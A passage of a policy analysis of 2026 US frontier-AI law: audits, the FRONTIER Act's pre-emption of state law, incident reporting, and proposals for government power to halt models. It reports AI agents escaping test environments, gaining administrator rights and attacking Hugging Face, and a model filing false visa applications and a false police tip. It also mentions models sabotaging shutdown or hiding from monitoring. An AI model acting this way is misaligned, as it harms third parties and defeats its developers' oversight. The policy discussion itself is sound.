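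The shortage of expertise is a more serious objection. Auditors need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies they would audit. California's 12-month rule for former employees is sensible, but it shrinks the pool further. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to enter the profession. It also suggests that Illinois officials publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

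Demand will probably produce more auditors, but it can't guarantee good ones by January 2028. The Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards", and the profession has yet to agree on them for frontier models. A shortage of auditors wouldn't delay new models, since Illinois lets developers release them before an audit. But the Act has no exception for a developer that can't find a qualified auditor. That developer might have to either break the law or hire someone who doesn't understand its models and could easily miss a serious problem.

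The public might then take a favourable report on Aldine to mean that its models are safe, when the auditor only checked that Aldine had kept a vague promise. Disclosing an audit's limits would help careful readers, but a company's advertising is likely to mention only the result. Illinois could reduce the problem by requiring each published summary to state prominently that the auditor did not assess whether the framework was adequate. A warning would not make Aldine's tests safer, which would require a minimum standard for the framework itself.

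## The FRONTIER Act and federal override of state law

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, outside verifiers would assess both whether the biggest developers follow their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are good enough. Illinois's audits don't assess the second. The bill would also pre-empt most state frontier AI laws, meaning that states could not enforce them.

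Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. Most of the bill comes from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two had already released on 4 June.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

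| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; file quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
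| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate |

The spending test would change which companies need a safety framework and an auditor. Of the two imaginary companies in the opening section, Birchwood would need both and Aldine would need neither, although California requires Aldine to publish a framework.

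The annual audit would resemble Illinois's, except that auditors could also question staff and examine systems. In the top tier, a verifier would go further and report at least every six months on whether the developer's framework and practices are adequate, sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on that response.

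A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved fell short, unless the developer had ignored its warning. This is a better incentive than Illinois gives its auditors. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

Verifiers would apply a weaker standard than the word "acceptable" suggests, because risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Kestrel, the large hypothetical developer, expects a model to bring $60 billion in benefits and puts the chance that it causes $1 trillion in damage at 3%. The expected loss is $30 billion, so the model would pass. The definition also doesn't depend on who gets the benefits and who would suffer the damage. Regulations could be stricter about frameworks, since officials must set minimum requirements for them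 within 180 days under the bill.

### The agency and the penalties

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system. The bill gives this office no budget apart from fees to cover the cost of registration. By contrast, the June draft authorised $300 million over three years for the Commerce Department's existing AI centre, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

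The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after an incident, and could read the verifier's full report. The bill includes no general power to inspect a company or demand its logs, so for developers below the top tier, the office would depend on what they and their auditors sent.

Its independence is also doubtful. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at Commerce's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An Under Secretary who owed the job to the Secretary would be open to similar pressure.

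The bill's penalties are tougher than the states'. A developer in any tier that broke its reporting duties could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. In the section on New York, Kestrel stood to gain $20 million by hiding an incident and had a 25% chance of being caught. Under the bill, its maximum penalty would reach $80 million after 80 days. If courts imposed the maximum, the expected penalty would then equal the gain, and hiding the incident for longer would lose money on average.

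The bill has no section on whistleblowers, unlike the June draft, so it would give employees less protection. It would, however, let members of the public report incidents confidentially.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have been reportable?

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident has four clauses that closely follow California's, but two of them drop California's requirement of a death or injury. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights alone would be enough, as would "loss of control of such model", which the bill doesn't define.

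The July attack would qualify on almost any reading of that phrase. OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and were attacking another company, and OpenAI could not have stopped them because it didn't know about the attack. If the models exceeded the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the attack by 23 July, 72 hours after it learned that its agents were involved.

As in California's law, the exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception clause, so OpenAI could not have used it to avoid reporting a loss of control. Wording elsewhere in the bill suggests that the definition also covers unreleased models. The pre-emption section refers to loss of control over "a deployed model", so the drafters could have limited the definition in the same way but didn't. Incident reports must also state whether internal use was involved.

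The earlier warnings are harder to classify and matter more. The deadline would start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

| What OpenAI's staff knew | Report due, if this was a loss of control |
|---|---|
| Late May: a message board and forbidden internet access | Around the start of June |
| 27 June: agents moving through the research network | 30 June |
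| 5 July: agents had gained administrator rights over a shared service | 8 July |

Any of these reports would have arrived before the attack began on 11 July. But a lawyer could argue that a company loses control of a model only when it can't stop or correct the model, and OpenAI took the shared service offline on 5 July. On a broader reading, a company loses control whenever an agent crosses a limit its developer set. That reading would cover all three dates, but also Anthropic's visa applications and many trivial escapes. The drafters should choose between these readings, because a company that has just found a leak will be tempted to choose the narrower one.

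Even a prompt report might not have protected Hugging Face. The Under Secretary would have to review it but would have no duty to warn possible victims. The office would also have had little time, because OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the last of the three deadlines.

The wider definition does fix California's 24-hour rule on imminent danger to life. A loss of control would count under it before anyone was hurt, so the duty to alert the police could apply while there was still time to help.

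### What states would lose

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risks. The table shows the likely effect on existing and proposed state rules.

| State rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and model reports in California, New York and Illinois | Displaced |
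| Incident reports to state agencies | Displaced, but state attorneys general could ask for copies of federal reports |
| Illinois's annual audit | Displaced |
| California's registry of auditors | Probably survives, because its duties fall on auditors |
| Consumer protection and other laws that don't single out AI developers | Survive |
| Rules protecting children, and rules on the state's own use of AI | Survive |
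| Security standards or shutdown orders | Outside the three areas, though a court might find a conflict with federal law |

State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law, so states would keep a role in enforcement. The last row is odd because states would lose the milder tools, such as asking what went wrong, but might keep the stronger ones.

The word "new" could cause litigation, because California could argue that SB 53's duties predate the federal law and so are not new. The sponsors intend the bill to override existing state duties too. Trahan's office said of the June draft that frontier safety laws in the three states would be "federalized", according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

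The override also covers more developers than the federal duties do, because it protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the duties begin at 10^26 operations. A company with a small model specialised in designing viruses would have no duties under the bill, and a state could not make it disclose or report catastrophic risks either. This gap would probably grow, because officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving about every eight months, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26-operation model after two years with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

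The bill would override state law as soon as it was enacted, but the federal duties would start later. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, officials would have until 28 August to open a channel for incident reports, and developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. For up to six months, developers might have no legal duty to report incidents to state or federal authorities.

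Another criticism is that the override could outlive the federal duties meant to replace state law. American courts usually strike down only the unlawful part of a statute, and the bill has no clause ending pre-emption when that happens. If a court ruled that compulsory model reports violate the right to free speech, states still couldn't enforce their own transparency laws. That loss might be small, since those laws would be open to the same challenge. It would be larger if the flaw were only in the federal law, for instance if a court found that Congress had given private verifiers too much government power. Illinois would then be unable to require its audits, even though its law didn't have that flaw. The June draft's override was broader but would have expired after three years, whereas the bill's has no end date. A single sentence tying each part of the override to the matching federal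 duty would solve the problem.

### One national rule or several

The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the June draft, said the country should not fall behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

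So far, California, New York and Illinois have similar frameworks and nearly identical definitions, so a company that reports within 72 hours and passes Illinois's audit would have done most of what all three require. Compliance would take more work if more states added their own requirements. Utah's HB 286 had the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law but would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it.

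Expertise is a better reason for a national rule. Few people can judge a frontier developer's safety work, and fifty states can't each hire them. A federal office could compare every developer's reports and draw on intelligence that states never see. These are reasons to create a federal office, but they don't justify forbidding states to act, since the office could share what it learned with them.

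States have the advantage of having already acted. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement on the June draft that state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to pass a ban, through a defence bill, also failed. If the first ban had passed, the three frontier laws might not exist.

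The FRONTIER Act is good evidence that Congress learns from states. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites lawyers at DLA Piper who thought the June draft drew on all three state laws. The draft used California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, while the July bill uses New York's 72-hour deadline. The July bill's audit clause closely follows Illinois's, and its loss-of-control clause matches California's but does not require death or injury. A permanent override would end most state experimentation in the areas where the law is least settled.

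A federal minimum that states could exceed would let states keep experimenting while covering developers nationwide. Rules would be less uniform, but states could limit the extra work by accepting federal reports, as New York's law already allows. Trahan has moved towards this position. Broadband Breakfast reported that more protective state laws would stand under a section-by-section summary she released on 19 November.

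### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in November and a vote by the full House in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without her fellow sponsor Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would narrow the override of state law, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

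The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version. But their 56 Senate seats will be four short of the number needed to end debate on most bills, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there is bipartisan interest in frontier safety, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

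### What the White House has done without a statute

Trump has rejected calls for more regulation and sought promises instead. In late September, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which he calls "morally binding". The companies agreed to use outside auditors, and their executives agreed to meet regularly to set best practices, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The accord sets no legally enforceable limits, and the companies can largely choose their own auditors and supervisory bodies, as the Hungarian news site 444 noted in *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026).

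Voluntary commitments can take effect sooner than laws. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), officials and company leaders set deadlines on 3 December for four of the accord's goals, including hiring external auditors by the end of the month. That is a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. But a company can meet this deadline by hiring an auditor who checks very little.

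The White House's Super Intelligence Force is a task force that deals with incidents, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip in October, the Force said that notifying the government and repairing the harm were not optional. Its statement named no penalties, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24 (*Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*).

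Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Either agency would need an existing law to enforce. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that hid an incident after publicly promising prompt disclosure might face a case, while a developer that had made no promise would be much less likely to face one.

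At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, to create ways for developers to send "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This range is wider than any state's definition of an incident and doesn't depend on harm. On 12 November Michael described progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Clayton has said that the Force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force can recommend mandatory reporting, but a general duty backed by fines would normally require an act of Congress. Its recommendations are due in February 2027, 120 days after it began.

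The October federal guidance also covers near misses. Hoefer explains that developers can tell the three agencies about events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The FRONTIER Act has no such category, so the voluntary system is broader than the bill on this point.

### The industry's agreement, and the limits of volunteering

AI companies also share safety information with one another under an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. They share information about weaknesses, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities, including hacking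 and autonomous action. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

A warning through this channel could have been useful in May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board and Anthropic's tests were already leaking. Nothing published shows whether OpenAI sent one. Hugging Face would not have received it because it isn't a participant. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments. It credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples.

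The Forum argues that companies should report near misses through voluntary channels, because they would share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty. Its members would benefit from narrow duties, but its concern is consistent with Wei and Heim's point that people who expect a fine don't volunteer their mistakes.

Voluntary reporting works much less well for serious incidents that a company would rather hide. CNA noted that companies disclosed some of the 2026 breakouts only after independent researchers had found them. An authority that depends on voluntary reports also can't tell whether a lack of reports means a lack of incidents, a problem that California's narrow definition already causes.

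The October episode may have made voluntary reporting less attractive. According to RMF24, Anthropic reported its own incidents to the government and within days faced a public demand for "immediate and full transparency" and for redress to those affected. Those demands may have been justified, but a company that kept quiet about a similar incident faced none, and other developers will have noticed. Legislators could offset this disincentive with a safe harbour for companies that report promptly, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't include one.

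A legal duty to report with only a small fine would not change a company's finances much. With no fine, hiding its incident would make financial sense for Kestrel unless it expected at least $80 million in lost business and lawsuits. Under New York's law, that threshold would be $79 million. The duty matters more inside the company, because once the law requires a report, Kestrel's lawyers must advise sending one, and an engineer who objects to silence can point to a statute. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would add a financial reason to report, which would grow for as long as Kestrel kept quiet.

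## Anthropic's draft bill and the power to stop a model

Reports and audits can show that a model is dangerous, but stopping it requires a separate power. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill that would let the federal government halt a model, but only if it persuaded a judge that a catastrophe was close. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Within four days Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite part of the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

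Anthropic would have to obey the rules it drafted, so it has an interest in how easily the government could use this power. In June the government had already forced it to take its two most advanced models offline for more than two weeks, without going to court first.

### When the government could act

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft bill would let the government block a model only if the risk came from a cyberattack, a model evading its developer's controls, or the creation or release of a biological weapon. The harm would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and either cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

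The two figures come from California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed in a statement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. California uses the figures to decide what a developer must plan for and report, while the draft also uses them to decide when the government may intervene. The draft's list of dangers is shorter because it omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which California's includes.

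Imminence may be the hardest condition to meet. A model that can help build a weapon is dangerous for as long as people can use it, but perhaps nobody will know when someone is going to try. Anthropic's own proposals in June were looser and would have let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

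Under the draft, the Commerce Department would be the only federal body that could act to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and it would have to petition the federal District Court in Washington. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. This is a demanding test, because judges usually give some weight to an agency's technical findings. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI adds that Commerce would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

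The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. His criticism is fair, but the omission probably matters less than he suggests, because a judge would weigh the harm of an order only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. Mentioning only that harm could still sway a hesitant judge against issuing an order.

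### What critics and supporters say

Many AI safety advocates disliked the draft. Hashim thinks it would arguably make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today, partly because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. According to Mowshowitz's earlier post, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, New York legislator Alex Bores asked how anyone could watch the summer's incidents and conclude that a June proposal was still sufficient.

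Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more sympathetic. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it offered more than other leading developers had, though its rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers were weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. He added that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit those two powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them.

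Some parts of the draft go further than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock welcomes its rules on evaluators' access to information, though he thinks they may conflict with constitutional limits on searches. Hashim praises its security provisions. According to Cimino, developers would have to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and a court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic, calls the power over internal use a big improvement.

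Cimino defends the court's role by comparing it with urgent workplace safety cases, where officials also ask a judge to act. He says the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar can't be so high that officials never use it. Mowshowitz replies that workplace safety officials can get a temporary order before the company has heard of the case. He thinks officials need to be able to act at least that fast on AI, because some of its failures may be irreversible, and he wants them to halt a model first and argue about it afterwards.

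### One emergency, step by step

The scenario below shows how long the draft's procedure might take. Its time intervals are assumptions, except for the 72-hour limit, which comes from the draft. An outside evaluator is testing a model that Kestrel, the hypothetical developer, plans to release on 31 March. On 1 March the model gets past its own safeguards against hacking and shuts down a replica of a regional power grid.

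| Date | Step | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The evaluator sees the first successful attack | Logs of one test on a replica |
| 11 March | The evaluator completes its assessment | Four successes in ten attempts, and an estimate of $3 billion in damage to a real grid |
| 14 March | The evaluator reports to Commerce | The evaluator's findings, but not necessarily the model |
| 21 March | Commerce petitions the court | The department's own tests, any intelligence about likely attackers, and reasons why milder measures would fail |
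| 24 March | The judge grants an order | Arguments and expert evidence from both sides |

The order arrives 23 days after the first warning and a week before the release, so in this case the procedure works. If Kestrel had already been selling the model, anyone who knew how to bypass the safeguards would have had those 23 days to attack a real grid with it.

The 72 hours start when the evaluator completes its assessment, not when it first sees the danger. No limit on how long the assessment can take appears in the published accounts, and an evaluator who fears losing Kestrel's contract could keep running tests. Congress could prevent this by copying New York's rule for developers and starting the period when the evaluator reasonably believes that the risk exists.

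The evaluator matters because, as Mowshowitz points out, it probably gives the government its only view inside the company. Yet the draft lets evaluators certify themselves. Bullock expects them to compete by offering developers the least troublesome audits at the lowest price. Cimino has said that Anthropic will propose requirements for evaluators and is considering ways to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one.

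Commerce would have trouble proving that the harm was imminent, because the tests show what the model can do but don't show that anyone is about to use it that way. Kestrel could argue that it will fix the bypass before release, that delaying the release would solve the problem without an order, and that a real grid has better defences than the replica. Commerce would have a much stronger case with intelligence that a criminal group was planning such an attack, but it won't often have that.

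The outcome also depends on how likely the harm must be, which none of the published accounts specifies. If a judge thinks a 5% chance of a $3 billion attack is an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, Commerce has a reasonable case. If the judge wants proof that the attack will probably happen, Commerce will almost always lose, because very few catastrophes look probable in advance. Congress could settle this by stating that Commerce must prove the risk is real but need not prove that the harm is more likely than not.

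This procedure would have been poorly suited to the Hugging Face breach. Agents regained internet access by the end of 8 July. Even if an evaluator had completed an assessment that day, it could have waited to report until 11 July, the day the attack began. Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no disclosed incident had caused harm on the scale the draft requires. Commerce would therefore have had to persuade a judge within days that the agents might do something far worse.

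### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

The American government had already shown that it could stop a model much faster. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *Export Controls Imposed on Anthropic Following Urgent Demand*, published by ModernAction, a website that tracks bills for campaigners, says the company had only 90 minutes to comply.

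The order remained secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the order's most likely legal basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

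Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company said these weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar said many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report considered the order an overreaction.

In late June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to add filters that block harmful hacking requests and to give the government access to models before release. The filters also caught some ordinary coding tasks, which temporarily went to an older model. The Indian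 Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) cites a letter, obtained by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had also promised to tell the government about malicious activity.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was justified. The new filters suggest that the models' safeguards could be improved, but with its two best products offline, Anthropic had a strong incentive to accept changes whether or not they were needed. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. No American law required a developer to get such approval, and there was no public standard for what a model had to do to get it.

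It is unclear how far Anthropic's draft would prevent a repeat. Cimino says the court procedure would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, Commerce could send the same kind of letter again without asking a judge, and would have good reason to, because a petition would be slow and uncertain. The draft would then restrain Commerce mainly when the department openly relied on safety grounds.

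### Other ways to stop a model

The June order helped inspire a rival proposal from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. He complained that the department had "awkwardly" resorted to an export law, according to the Hungarian report *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (Mandiner, 2026). His AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown itself. The table compares these designs with two others.

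| Design | Who decides | What justifies a halt | Must a judge agree first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe from one of three sources | Yes |
| Export order of June 2026 | Commerce | Unpublished national security concerns | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | No |
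| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Congress, by a general ban | Deploying a model without taking part in federal testing | No |

Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers to be able to cut off users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the model down. The vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar shutdown rule. Any order from officials would have to be proportionate, so they might first restrict one ability, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would carry out the order, keep the weights and records, and confirm that it had complied, which officials could check with on-site inspections. The company could ask for a review.

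The bill's triggers include conduct that has not yet hurt anyone, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from monitoring. This makes it much easier to use than Anthropic's draft. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a structured test and mostly involved an unreleased model, even though the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its role in that breach.

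A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. Kestrel, with $20 billion in annual revenue, earns about $55 million a day, so the penalty would take 36% of its revenue for as long as it refused. That is a much stronger reason to comply than the states' fixed penalties. Kestrel might still refuse if it believed a shutdown would drive away most of its customers.

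Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expects companies to treat the law's safety requirements as sufficient instead of competing to exceed them, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). His first objection is persuasive for an attack that lasts three days, especially because developers would have 15 days to report an incident. It is weaker for a model that stays on sale for months after someone discovers the danger, or for a developer that can't switch off its own agents.

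The FRONTIER Act would also let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a reader's analysis of the bill, argues that officials would learn about many harmless incidents but could act only on large ones. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill when disagreements with Anthropic delayed it. The company objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, according to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report on the three senators. The objection suggests that the limits on government power in Anthropic's draft reflect a firm preference and not just hurried drafting.

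### Approval before release, and California's study

Governments could avoid having to prove an imminent danger by checking models before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and ban developers from deploying a covered model without taking part, according to the bill-tracking website LegisTrack. The department could demand code, training data and model weights. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that wants much stricter limits on AI, welcomes the bill as a foundation for government oversight.

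Under this approach, Kestrel would have to hand over evidence before it could sell anything, and officials would not need to find the danger within days. But the ban applies only to developers that stay out of the programme, so it would not stop a developer that took part and whose model did badly. A full approval system would also need a standard for passing and a power to refuse models that fell short. Safe models would then have to wait along with dangerous ones. Testing before release would also not stop agents from escaping during a company's own tests.

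The United States has already tried an informal version. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". A statute could limit the government's discretion by setting a deadline for the tests and requiring published grounds for refusal.

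In California, Governor Newsom's September order asked for recommendations on whether a "government-verified" kill switch would be feasible and effective, according to Mondaq. In November the experts recommended both verified shutdown procedures and emergency orders by the state.

An inspector could check such a procedure with a drill. Kestrel might have to stop 1,200 agents within ten minutes, on a weekend, without help from the engineers who designed the system. The drill would expose missing permissions or agents that nobody had listed. It wouldn't show whether Kestrel's staff would recognise a real emergency, and failing to recognise one was OpenAI's main problem in June and July. Anthropic's draft might block the state's orders but not its drills, since Cimino says the company wants states to keep a role in regulating developers' ability to shut down a model.

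### What an order can reach

Stopping a release is the simplest case, because the developer still controls every copy. A company that provides a model over the internet can also withdraw it later, as Anthropic did within hours in June, but this can disrupt customers' services. A hospital that has built its appointment system on the model would need a replacement that day, which is why the AI Kill Switch Act could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

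Internal use is harder to stop and may matter more, as the Hugging Face breach showed. The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model covers only models on the market, and the AI Kill Switch Act has a similar limit. Anthropic's draft covers internal use, but the judge would need to know about a system that only the developer and perhaps its evaluator can see.

An order to stop training would prevent a dangerous ability from developing further. But officials would have to predict what the model will be able to do, so the evidence would usually be weaker than for a finished model. Calvin reads the draft as covering development, subject to the same high bar. Eight states that are suing OpenAI want a much broader order. The injunction they have requested would bar the company from further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and from creating models that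 can improve themselves until it can ensure that they share human values. Calvin fears that the draft would remove state courts' power to grant such requests.

An order to a developer cannot recall weights that are already public. A government could make websites remove the files, but anyone who had downloaded them could keep running the model. The government's only good opportunity to stop an open model is before publication, when there is the least evidence of how people will use it.

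### How much proof, and for how long

Wrongful and late halts both do damage, and the amount of proof needed to justify a halt depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose halting a Kestrel model costs the company and its users $50 million a day, while leaving a dangerous one running would cause $20 billion in damage. An 18-day halt costs $900 million, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 4.5% ($900 million ÷ $20 billion). A three-day halt costs $150 million and is worthwhile above 0.75%. These figures assume that the halt prevents the harm, for example because the company uses the time to fix its safeguards.

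This supports a compromise between Cimino's position and Mowshowitz's. Officials could halt a model for a few days on fairly modest evidence, but would need a judge's approval, based on stronger evidence, to extend the halt. Under such a rule, Commerce could have acted just as fast on 12 June but would have had to justify the remaining two weeks of its order. The law would also have to prevent officials from issuing repeated short orders on the same facts.

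Court review doesn't guarantee protection from political misuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in two lawsuits. A federal judge in California blocked the designation while the case continues, but an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* (2026). Anthropic's draft would send every case to a court in Washington, and appeals from that court would normally go to the same appeals court that declined to halt the restrictions.

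The dispute made people suspect that the June order was also a punishment. The government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, which is some evidence against this, although a request is milder than an order. If Commerce had published its reasons, outsiders could have compared how it treated the two companies. Published reasons, a stated test and a quick hearing would make political misuse easier to detect under any of these designs. Officials could withhold details that would help an attacker.

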